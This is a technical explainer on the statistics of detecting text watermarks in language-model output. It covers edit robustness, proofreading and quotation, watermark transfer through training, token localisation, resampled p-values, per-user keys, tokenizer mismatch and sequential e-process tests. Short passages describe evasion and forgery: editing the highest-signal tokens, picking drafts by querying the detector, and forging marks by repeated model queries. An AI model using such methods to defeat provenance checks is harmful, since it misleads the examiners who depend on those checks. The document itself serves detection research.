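Kuditipudi and colleagues proved a bound on detection after someone substitutes tokens. The proof assumes that, given the original text, the edited text is independent of both the real key and the comparison key. The editor may use the original text in any way but must have no other information about the key. Someone who rewrites an answer for style meets this condition, but someone who checks each change with the detector doesn't, because the detector's results provide further information about the key.

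For inverse transform sampling, the bound depends on

$$\tilde a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\tilde y_i = y_i\}(1-p_i) - \mathbf{1}\{\tilde y_i \ne y_i\}\frac{1}{N-1}\right],$$

where $y_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ are the original and edited tokens, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to $y_i$, and $N$ is the vocabulary size. Each surviving token contributes $1-p_i$, and each replacement subtracts almost nothing. The chance that a fresh key fits at least as well as the real one is at most about $2n\exp(-m\tilde a^2/288)$ for a key of $n$ elements. Replacing half the tokens at random roughly halves $\tilde a$, so the bound requires four times as much text. With the 256-element key and OPT-1.3B's average, it falls to 1% at about 28,000 tokens instead of 7,000.

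The bound for insertions and deletions is even weaker. With the same average, it guarantees nothing once the editor has changed more than about one token in a thousand, although in the experiments the test still detected the watermark after far heavier editing.

With context-hashed keys, each replacement also changes the scores of the next few tokens. If the context is four tokens long and an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% of positions keep their signal ($0.9^5$). If the editor replaces 30%, about 17% do.

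Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, model such a text as a mixture. Let $Y_t$ be the keyed number for token $t$ in a Gumbel-max watermark. The test compares

$$H_0: Y_t \sim \mu_0 \quad\text{with}\quad H_1: Y_t \sim (1-\varepsilon)\mu_0 + \varepsilon\mu_{1,t}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and $\mu_{1,t}$, the distribution for an intact watermarked token, puts more weight on high numbers. The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the share of positions that keep their signal.

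Light editing can make watermarks much harder to detect when the text is predictable. Li and colleagues generated 400-token texts with OPT-1.3B at a low temperature. With a 1% cutoff, a detector that added up token scores caught 87.8% of the unedited texts and 64.7% after synonyms replaced 5% of the tokens. It caught 30.2% when the replaced 5% were the tokens with the strongest signal, which an ordinary writer couldn't find without the key.

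A sum is vulnerable because random variation from all the tokens can hide a strong signal in a few. Li and colleagues' alternative, the truncated goodness-of-fit test, looks for an excess of extreme tokens. It gives each token its own p-value, $1-Y_t$, and finds the share $F(r)$ of these that are at or below each threshold $r$. In one version, it then computes

$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{(F(r)-r)^2}{r(1-r)}$$

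wherever $F(r)$ exceeds $r$, and keeps the highest value. Suppose 14 of 400 tokens have p-values of 0.01 or less, where chance predicts 4. The formula gives 12.6. The same excess of ten tokens at $r = 0.5$, 210 instead of 200, gives only 0.5.

The test excludes thresholds very close to zero so that a single extreme token can't decide the result. One token p-value of 0.00001 among 400 would give a test statistic of about 124, and roughly one unwatermarked text in 250 contains a token that extreme.

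Li and colleagues set the cutoff by simulating independent uniform numbers, so repeated pairs would make the cutoff too lenient. A detector can drop the repeats or use the same statistic in a key-resampling test.

They also prove limits on what any test can detect, assuming a fixed vocabulary. If the number of surviving positions grows more slowly than the square root of the text's length, no test works, however long the text. Otherwise, detection also depends on how predictable the tokens are. Let $n^{-p}$ be the share of positions that survive, and $n^{-q}$ the total probability that the model gives to all tokens except the most likely one. A test based on a sum works for long texts if $p+q<1/2$, while the new test works if $2p+q<1$, which is the best possible. For a text of 10,000 tokens where that total probability is 2.5%, ignoring constants, the sum needs about 40% of positions to survive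 and the new test needs about 6%.

Li and colleagues' algorithm classifies every text below the cutoff as human-written. This conclusion is too strong because a heavily edited chatbot answer can also fall below the cutoff.

### Human text that a watermarked model edits

When a model proofreads a letter and returns a corrected copy, it generates the whole letter again. It assigns a probability close to 1 to each token it copies, so the watermark key has almost no influence on those tokens, and most of the signal comes from the corrections.

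Suppose a model corrects ten tokens of a 400-token letter and copies the rest, giving each copied token a probability of 99.9% and each correction 50%. By Kuditipudi and colleagues' calculation for the score $-\log U$, the watermark shifts the expected total by $390 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 0.5 \approx 5.4$, against a standard deviation of 20. A detector with a 1% cutoff would flag about 2% of such letters. If the model translated the letter instead, and its token choices were as unpredictable as Alpaca-7B's were on average, the shift would be 112, and the detector would flag nearly every letter.

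Anthropic's explanation of its watermark is consistent with this. The watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little to detect, while a translation carries the watermark throughout. Real corrections can leave more to detect than this example suggests, as they did in the classroom simulation.

A small p-value for a text of mixed authorship correctly rejects independence, and the reader can conclude that Claude probably chose some of the words. Anthropic states that a detected watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this", and that it has no bearing on authorship or ownership. On its help page, Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", because people also use Claude to summarise and convert files whose content came from elsewhere. The result is evidence that a student broke a school's ban on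 all use of Claude, but much weaker evidence if the school bans only essays that Claude drafted.

Many ordinary documents fall into this category. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press releases that people draft and then have Claude tidy, translate or format. The EU AI Act's marking rule exempts text that a model has only proofread, as Stan reports, but Claude's watermark doesn't make that exception.

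According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), comparing the detector's results on model-written text with its results on human text that the model has lightly edited would settle how serious the problem is. The paper also notes the concern that detection disadvantages non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI writing assistance.

*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* proposes that providers write rules for when and how to watermark, which could include leaving responses to some requests unmarked. If a provider exempted proofreading, a detected watermark would be better evidence that the model wrote the text. But the provider would have to recognise when a request for "proofreading" was really a request for a rewrite.

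Even perfect watermark detection would not show where the ideas in a text came from. In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue that AI-influenced wording may correlate poorly with a person's intellectual contribution. For example, the scientist who had Claude translate her paper would leave a strong watermark, while a student who took a whole argument from Claude and wrote it in her own words would leave none.

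### Quotation, selection and forgery

If a person writes every sentence of their own argument but quotes a watermarked chatbot, the text they submit still depends on the key. Kuditipudi and colleagues' alignment search can find a pasted paragraph in a long essay, and it works just as well when that paragraph is in quotation marks.

Sander and colleagues placed one 400-token watermarked passage in Wikipedia text to measure how far the passage could be diluted and still be detected. A test of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Their localised detector, which also tests windows of different lengths and corrects for the number of windows, still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens, where the passage made up 3.3% of the document. When they split the passage into pieces across an 8,000-token document, detection held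 up with three pieces but weakened with five.

If the test gives a low p-value for a document with quotations, it rejects the hypothesis that the whole text is independent of the watermark key. The reader can conclude that some passage probably came from the model, but not that the author passed it off as their own. An examiner can remove the quotations and test the rest, as long as they decide what to remove before seeing any scores. Removing quotations doesn't help when a writer copies from a web page without knowing that Claude wrote it.

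Text that the model had no part in writing can also depend on the key if someone used the detector's results to choose it. Suppose someone writes 20 drafts, runs each through the detector and submits the one with the lowest p-value. If the drafts' p-values are independent, the chance that the submitted draft has a p-value of 1% or less is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Drafts of the same essay share wording, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 1%. An author who wants to avoid an accusation would instead submit the draft with the highest p-value, which makes a false positive very unlikely.

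According to Earp, researchers have queried a model repeatedly and learned enough about its watermark to make other text appear watermarked. A small p-value for such a forgery shows that someone had information about the key, but it doesn't show that the supposed author used the model or even made the changes.

### Models trained on watermarked text

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up part of the watermark. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to mathematics problems with a Gumbel-max, TextSeal or SynthID-Text watermark. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 to 2,400 of the solutions for each watermark.

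To look for traces of the key, they fed the training solutions back to the smaller model and scored the token it considered most likely at each position. They scored each context only the first time it appeared in a solution, because the model might otherwise copy a high-scoring token from earlier in that solution. They also dropped repeated pairs across solutions. All three watermarks had transferred. For TextSeal without entropy weights, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-84}$.

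That number reflects the amount of text scored, between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens for each watermark. It corresponds to about 19 standard deviations, or roughly 0.015 per token. Over a 400-token essay, this shift adds up to 0.3 standard deviations, so a detector with a 1% cutoff would flag about 2% of such essays. The detector would need around 24,000 tokens to catch half of them. The trace may well be weaker in new text, since the researchers measured it on solutions the model had trained on.

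Here too, the test correctly rejects independence. For a long enough text, the reader can conclude that the provider's output probably influenced the wording, but the writer may have used only a competitor's model that was trained on that output.

### Locating the tokens that carry a signal

For a document from mixed sources, showing where the watermark signal appears would be more useful than reporting a single p-value. The change-point methods described earlier look for continuous passages, so they suit pasted paragraphs better than scattered edits. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that selects individual tokens.

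SPOT gives each token a p-value, tries a range of thresholds and estimates how many of the selected tokens would be mistakes. If a share $\hat S(r)$ of tokens has p-values below $r$, and an estimated share $\hat\varepsilon$ of all tokens still carries a signal, then the estimated share of mistakes among the selected tokens is

$$\frac{(1-\hat\varepsilon)\,r}{\hat S(r)}.$$

Suppose half of a 400-token text still carries a signal. At a threshold of 0.05, about 10 of the 200 tokens without a signal should pass by chance, so if 60 tokens pass in total, about 17% of them are probably mistakes. At 0.01, about 2 should pass by chance, so if 25 pass in total, the estimate is 8%. SPOT uses the loosest threshold that meets its target, so that it selects as many tokens as possible. With a target of 10%, it would choose 0.01 over 0.05.

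Blanchet and colleagues distinguish between detection, discovery and classification. Detection means showing that the text contains a signal somewhere. Discovery means finding at least one token that carries the signal, while the share of selected tokens that are mistakes falls towards zero as texts get longer. Classification means finding nearly all the tokens that carry it, with almost no mistakes. They prove that discovery is harder than detection, and that classification is impossible for any method that judges each token only by its own keyed number.

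Classification fails because many tokens with a signal have p-values similar to those of tokens without one. If the model gave a token a probability of 95%, its p-value falls below 0.01 about 1.05% of the time, compared with 1% for a token without a signal. If the model gave it 10%, this happens 9.6% of the time. A method that selected all the predictable tokens from the model would also select most of the human-written tokens.

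Discovery is also constrained because a single token provides limited evidence of whether it carries a signal. For a keyed number $y$, the likelihood ratio between a token with a signal and one without is $\sum_w y^{1/P_w-1}$, where $P_w$ is the model's probability for word $w$. This ratio can't exceed the number of words in the vocabulary and is usually far smaller. If only one token in 1,000 carries a signal, a token with a ratio of 30 has about a 3% chance of carrying one.

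With a fixed vocabulary, the share of mistakes can't fall to zero. The theorem that SPOT achieves discovery assumes the supply of rare words grows with the length of the text. Blanchet and colleagues defend this as an approximation to successive models, noting that Llama's vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The theorem controls mistakes only for long texts and up to an unspecified constant, so a 10% target doesn't guarantee 10% on a single page.

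SPOT was tested on 400-token continuations that OPT-1.3B generated for 1,000 news-like documents, with a three-token context. Of the tokens with a surviving signal, the table shows the percentage found by SPOT and by WISER, the faster change-point method, when each could wrongly select at most 5% of the other tokens.

| Edit | Method | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
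| Random substitution | SPOT | 43.2 | 20.2 | 11.8 |
| Random substitution | WISER | 19.8 | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| Random deletion | SPOT | 42.8 | 20.0 | 10.6 |
| Random deletion | WISER | 17.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Replacing high-scoring tokens | SPOT | 34.8 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| Replacing high-scoring tokens | WISER | 29.8 | 15.0 | 10.9 |

Choosing tokens at random would find 5%, so both methods do little better than chance on the most predictable text. Suppose 100 of a text's 400 tokens carry a signal. At its rates for random substitution, SPOT would select about 43 of them at temperature 1, along with 15 others. At temperature 0.5, it would select about 12 and the same number of others, 15, so most of the selected tokens would carry no signal. These results also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers tuned both methods using the correct answers, which an examiner wouldn't have.

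The correct answers show where a signal survived, not who chose the words. A token counts as carrying a signal only if it and the three tokens before it match an unbroken watermarked stretch of the original. Replacing one word can therefore remove four tokens from the count, three of which the model wrote. The model may still have written a sentence that SPOT leaves unmarked. A word that SPOT marks in a proofread letter could be Claude's correction or a word of the writer's that happens to fit the key.

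## Very small p-values, many keys and repeated checks

A p-value of 1% is weak support for an accusation when a detector examines thousands of texts, tries many keys on each one, or rechecks a text as it grows. A stricter cutoff helps, but it takes a lot of computation in the key-resampling test. With $T$ fresh keys, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(T+1)$, so a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 fresh keys. The cutoff of 1 in 40,000, which protects most long-lived keys, needs at least 39,999.

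### How precise a resampled p-value is

A text's ideal p-value is the share of all possible keys that would score it at least as high as the real key does. The detector estimates this share, $p$, from $T$ random keys, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}.$$

Suppose an essay's ideal p-value is 1.2%. With 999 fresh keys, the estimated p-value has a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points, and a detector with a 1% cutoff flags the essay in about 24% of runs. With 99,999 fresh keys, the detector almost never flags it. Keeping the standard deviation to a tenth of the p-value takes about $100/p$ keys, which is 10,000 for a p-value of 1% and 10 million for a p-value of 1 in 100,000.

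Using the minimum number of keys makes the test miss some watermarks. With 39,999 fresh keys and a cutoff of 1 in 40,000, a single fresh key that matches the real key's score keeps the text from being flagged. The detector therefore misses a watermarked text with an ideal p-value of 1 in 100,000 a third of the time, even though that value is well below the cutoff. With 399,999 fresh keys, the cutoff allows up to nine matches, and the detector catches the same text 99% of the time.

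The false-positive guarantee already accounts for the p-value varying between runs, because the proof treats the fresh keys as random. The guarantee doesn't hold if someone runs the test five times and reports the lowest p-value. They can instead pool the five sets of fresh keys into one larger test, provided they decided on five runs in advance.

A resampled p-value should also never be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn that such zeros do particular harm when an analyst runs many tests. The usual correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which leaves a zero unchanged. The pseudocode for the shortcut that Kuditipudi and colleagues used in their main experiments leaves out the added 1, so a text whose test statistic is more extreme than those of all 5,000 reference passages gets a p-value of exactly zero.

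### Cost, and ways to reduce it

If a context-hashed watermark uses a simple sum of token scores, testing a text under one key takes about one hash per token. Testing a 200-token text under 40,000 keys then takes about 8 million hashes, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

The aligned statistic for position keys is much slower. It makes up to $mn$ comparisons between blocks of $k$ tokens for a text of $m$ tokens and a key of $n$ elements. In the edit-distance version, each comparison fills a grid of about $k^2$ entries, so one key takes on the order of $mnk^2$ operations. Kuditipudi and colleagues timed their statistics on a laptop with a key of 10,000 elements, a length they chose with ten 100-token answers in mind. The times in the table are theirs multiplied by the number of keys, including the real one.

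| Statistic | One key | 40,000 keys | 100,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform | 0.004 seconds | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Inverse transform, edit distance | 0.60 seconds | 7 hours | 17 hours |
| Gumbel-max | 2.20 seconds | 24 hours | 2.5 days |
| Gumbel-max, edit distance | 3.21 seconds | 36 hours | 3.7 days |

The time grows in proportion to the key's length, so the 256-element key from most of their experiments would cut the 36 hours to about 55 minutes. Several processors can also share the work, because the detector scores each key separately.

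The detector doesn't need the full set of keys for most unwatermarked texts. *Sequential Monte Carlo p-values* (Besag and Clifford, 1991) describes a test that stops as soon as $h$ fresh keys score at least as high as the real key. If that happens at the $L$-th fresh key, the p-value is $h/L$. If it doesn't happen within $T$ keys, the detector uses the ordinary formula. The test stays valid because $L$ is at least $l$ only when the real key ranks among the top $h$ of $l$ keys, which has probability $h/l$ if there are no ties.

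With $h = 10$ and a maximum of 39,999 fresh keys, the detector tries about 92 keys on average for an unwatermarked text. If the user only wants to know whether the p-value reaches 1 in 40,000, the detector can stop at the first match, after about 11 keys on average for such a text. Strongly watermarked texts still need nearly all 39,999, so the saving is greatest when few texts carry the watermark.

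A provider can also draw one set of fresh keys and use it for every text. This helps when keys take a lot of work to prepare, for instance because each must pass a screen, and it gives a text the same p-value on every run. The detector still has to score each text under every key. The test remains valid for every text on average over draws of the whole set, but an unlucky set shifts all the results in the same direction.

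Reusing the scores themselves saves far more work, because the detector then scores each new text only once. Kuditipudi and colleagues' shortcut does this, but it assumes that the new text resembles the reference passages.

Another way to get very small p-values is to score the text under perhaps 999 fresh keys, fit a curve to the scores and extrapolate, but the result is accurate only if the curve matches the tail of the score distribution. For a 200-token Gumbel-max text with a score of 270, a fitted normal curve would repeat the normal formula's error and give a p-value about ten times too small. A curve fitted only to the top scores would probably do better, but it can miss the effect of rare combinations of green pairs. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and five different pairs each occur 20 times, all five are green under one key in 1,024. A set of 999 fresh keys contains no such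 key about 38% of the time, and the extrapolation is then based only on keys that make at most four of the pairs green.

When the statistic is a plain sum and the detector scores each pair once, the gamma or binomial formula is better because it gives the ideal p-value directly, however small.

### Searching through alignments and windows

A detector that tries many settings, such as alignments, windows or tokenizers, and reports the highest score gives every text many chances to look watermarked. The key-resampling test accounts for this exactly if the detector repeats the whole search under every fresh key, because the highest score is itself a test statistic.

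When different settings produce scores on different scales, the detector needs to put the scores on a common scale before taking the maximum. For example, a 400-token window has a larger total score than a 50-token window even in human text. The detector can use a formula to convert each score to a p-value, even an inaccurate one, and keep the smallest.

The Bonferroni correction is simpler and, with $J$ settings, flags a text only if some p-value is at most $\alpha/J$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-positive rate is at most $J \times \alpha/J = \alpha$, whether or not the tests are independent.

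Bonferroni correction works well with formula p-values. For a 200-token text and a Gumbel-max position key of 256 elements, with no edits, the gamma formula is exact for each alignment. But a detector that applied a 1% cutoff to the best of 256 nearly independent alignments would flag about 92% of human texts. Bonferroni lowers the cutoff to about 0.004%, which raises the required score from 234 to 261 and needs no extra keys.

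With resampled p-values, a Bonferroni correction requires many fresh keys. If a detector searches 500 windows with an overall false positive rate of 1%, a window must have a p-value of 0.002% or less to count as a detection, which takes at least 49,999 fresh keys. Ranking the maximum score across windows against the maxima under fresh keys can reach 1% with only 99 keys. This also loses less power when windows overlap, because Bonferroni corrects for 500 separate chances even if the windows are nearly identical.

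### A separate key for each user

Some watermarks give each user a different key, so that the provider can trace a text to an account. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, examine detectors that also use these keys to decide whether a text is watermarked. Such a detector scores the text under every user's key and compares the highest score with a threshold. Each new user's key gives unwatermarked text another chance to exceed the threshold. If one key has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 1,000 independent keys have a combined rate of about 1%, and 100,000 keys about 63%.

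Fu and Russell hold the rate of missed watermarks constant, so in their analysis more users mean more false positives. A provider could instead accept more misses and raise the threshold as users join. For a 200-token Gumbel-max text and an overall false positive rate of 1%, the required score is 234 with one key and about 290 with a million.

Ranking can handle a moderate number of users without a correction for multiple testing. For example, the detector can pool 100 user keys with 9,900 fresh ones and flag the text if a user's key gives the highest score. If the text is independent of all 10,000 keys, this happens exactly 1% of the time, ignoring ties. With a million users, the same test would need 99 million fresh keys, so a p-value formula with a Bonferroni correction is more practical.

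Fu and Russell's solution, Dual Watermark, uses a hash of the context to choose between a key shared by all users and the individual user's key at each position in a text. The detector tests for a watermark using only the positions with the shared key, so the number of users doesn't affect that test. It then names the user whose key gives the highest score at the other positions. A stricter version requires both scores to pass their thresholds, which can only reduce false positives.

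Splitting the positions weakens each signal. Even so, a normal approximation suggests that, with an even split and a 1% target, the shared test needs less text than a corrected search once there are more than about 20 users. With a million users, the search needs almost three times as much text as the shared test.

However, the shared test doesn't protect individual users from a mistaken accusation. Some user always has the highest score, even when edits have destroyed the user-specific signal or the responsible account is missing from the list. The provider still needs a second test that corrects for the number of users before naming someone.

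### When nobody knows the tokenizer

Language models divide text into tokens differently. The word "watermark" is one token for some models and two or three for others, so a detector with the wrong tokenizer looks up the wrong keyed numbers. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured the effect with six tokenizers. For red-green lists, the detection rate fell from 99.6% with the right tokenizer to between 1.3% and 1.7% with the others. The threshold was set to flag 1% of human texts, so hardly any signal remained.

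Someone who doesn't know which model produced a text might try all six tokenizers. Wang and Li tested this search on human texts, using a separate 1% threshold for each tokenizer and no correction. The searches flagged the following percentages:

| Watermark | Human texts flagged by the search (%) |
|---|---|
| Red-green lists | 5.80 |
| SynthID-Text | 5.80 |
| SIR, which also uses the meaning of the text | 5.37 |
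| Gumbel-max with position keys | 5.63 |
| Inverse transform | 5.73 |

Six independent tests would flag 5.85%. The results are very close to this, so different tokenizers seem to give nearly independent chances of a false positive. Bonferroni, which gives each tokenizer a cutoff of about 0.17%, is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary. Wang and Li set each threshold on the same human texts they then searched, which fixed the single-tokenizer rates at about 1% in advance, so the experiment shows how little the false positives overlap but not whether the thresholds would work on other texts.

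No correction helps if the right tokenizer is missing from the list. The false-positive rate stays under control, but the search has almost no power, so a negative result is weak evidence that the text has no watermark.

ByteMark avoids the search by attaching the watermark to bytes, the units computers use to store text. A keyed function gives each byte a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the eight bytes before it. The detector averages these numbers, counting each combination of a byte and its preceding eight bytes only once, and needs no tokenizer.

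Wang and Li checked the resulting formula on five collections of human text in English, Chinese and German. They cut each text to 400 characters and scored it under five keys, which gave 30,000 results. The false positive rates at $z > 2$ ranged from 1.9% to 2.4%, close to the 2.28% that the normal curve predicts. No results exceeded $z = 4$, compared with about one expected. When the detector counted repeats, 0.48% of the results for Chinese text exceeded $z = 4$, about 150 times the predicted rate.

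These figures support the formula when averaged over keys, but five keys are too few to show how much the rate varies from key to key. Eight bytes cover only a word or two of English, so many passages share scored combinations, and an unlucky key could favour those combinations. Wang and Li also intend all participating providers to share one key, so a bad key would affect them all.

### Checking a text as it grows

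A platform may want to detect a watermark while a chatbot is still writing or an agent is still acting. If it runs an ordinary 1% test after every token, it will flag any unwatermarked text that continues long enough, because the standardised sum of random scores eventually passes any fixed cutoff, by the law of the iterated logarithm. A Bonferroni correction can handle a few planned checks, such as ten checks at 0.1% each, but not an unlimited number.

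E-values allow checks without a fixed schedule. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis holds. An e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property whenever someone stops, as long as they decide to stop using only what they have seen so far.

For example, a bet can start with a total of 1 and multiply it by $2U$ after each token, where $U$ is the token's Gumbel-max number. In unwatermarked text, $U$ averages one half, so each factor averages 1. Watermarking tends to raise $U$. Values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 take the total to $1.8 \times 1.6 \times 1.9 \approx 5.5$, and a value of 0.2 on the next token would reduce it to 2.2.

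The detector flags the text when the total $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 100 for a 1% limit. Ville's inequality guarantees that

$$P\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

We can see why by stopping the bet when the total first reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $n$ tokens if it hasn't. The average total at that point is at most 1. If $q$ is the probability that the total has reached $1/\alpha$, those cases alone contribute at least $q/\alpha$ to the average. So $q/\alpha \le 1$, and therefore $q \le \alpha$. This is true for every $n$, so it covers any number of checks.

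The methods published in 2026 differ mainly in how they choose the bets. Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, use

$$M_t = (1-\lambda)^t e^{\lambda S_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ Gumbel-max scores and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The detector needs to store only the running total. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a text whose scores average 1.5 reaches 100 after about 60 tokens. If the scores average less than about 1.12, the total shrinks even though the watermark is present. Luo and colleagues therefore also propose versions that estimate $\lambda$ from earlier tokens or average over many values of it.

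Being able to stop at any time reduces power somewhat. At 200 tokens and $\lambda = 0.2$, the total reaches 100 only if the score is at least 246, while a single test at that length requires a score of 234.

*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) lets the bets adapt more freely. A decreasing function turns each token's p-value, $1-U$, into a factor that averages 1 under the null. The detector may choose a new function before each token, based on all the earlier tokens. Su and colleagues recommend averaging two e-processes. One adjusts the size of its bets to whatever would have worked best so far, and the other fits a decreasing curve to the earlier p-values.

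*Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio for each factor, averaged over plausible assumptions about how predictable the model's tokens are. Wrong assumptions reduce power but don't increase false positives, as long as each predicted distribution sums to exactly 1. Small errors can accumulate, though. If each factor averaged 1.001 instead of 1, the bound after 1,000 tokens would be 2.7% instead of 1%. Ma's implementation uses numerical interpolation, and Ma does not claim a certified guarantee for it under continuous checking.

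All three methods assume that, in unwatermarked text, each new keyed number has its usual distribution whatever came before. Ma lists repeated contexts, reused hashes and key collisions among the ways this assumption can fail. With the simple $2U$ bet, one pair repeated 20 times would take the total past 100 under more than a third of keys, so the detector must skip repeats here too. The guarantee also averages over random keys, so a bad key that stays in use for a long time remains a risk.

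The experiments provide little evidence about human writing. Su and colleagues used simulated tokens and text generated by OPT-1.3B, and Luo and colleagues also used simulations and model-generated text. Ma states that the paper's benchmark texts, which came from two small models, don't support a claim of validity under continuous checking. For human writing, the false-positive limit depends on the assumption about the keyed numbers.

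Ville's cutoff is also stricter than necessary for most e-processes, because it has to cover the worst case. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* instead runs the same e-process on many null sequences up to a fixed length and sets the cutoff by ranking the highest total from each. With 999 sequences and a 1% limit, the cutoff is the 990th smallest of the 999 maxima. The guarantee then holds only up to the chosen length.

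For a finished text, the detector can generate the null sequences by scoring the text under fresh keys. The procedure is then a key-resampling test with a search over stopping points. While the text is still being written, the detector can't score the rest of it, so it has to simulate the keyed numbers and rely on the independence assumption again.

E-processes can also test many keys at once, because an average of e-processes is an e-process. With one key for each of 1,000 users and a 1% limit on false positives, the average must reach 100, which happens if one user's e-process reaches 100,000. This is as strict as Bonferroni when only one key shows a signal, but smaller values under several keys can together reach the threshold.

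### How many people a detector would wrongly flag

If a university tests 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a false-positive rate of 1% means 100 expected false flags, averaged over random keys. In the earlier example with 500 pairs, the rate was 0.5% or 6% depending on the key, which would mean 50 or 600 false flags.

At a cutoff of 1 in 40,000, the expected number of false flags falls to 0.25, and the chance of at least one is about 22% if the results are independent. To bring that chance down to 1%, the university would need a cutoff of about one in a million. A key-resampling test would then need 999,999 fresh keys for any essay it flagged.

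The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many essays carry the watermark. The table extends the earlier example of 10,000 essays, in which the detector catches 80% of watermarked essays at a 1% cutoff. At the stricter cutoff, it is assumed to catch 60%.

| Watermarked essays | False flags at 1% | Correct flags at 1% | Share of flags that are false at 1% | Share of flags that are false at 1 in 40,000 |
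|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 93% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 800 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 4,000 | 1.2% | 0.004% |

A p-value of 1% does not mean there is a 1% chance that a person wrote the text, because that chance also depends on how common watermarked essays are.

A likelihood ratio like Ma's can be combined with the share of essays that carry the watermark. If that share is 1% and the ratio for one essay is 100, the odds that the essay is watermarked rise from 1:99 to about even, assuming that the ratio describes watermarked text accurately.
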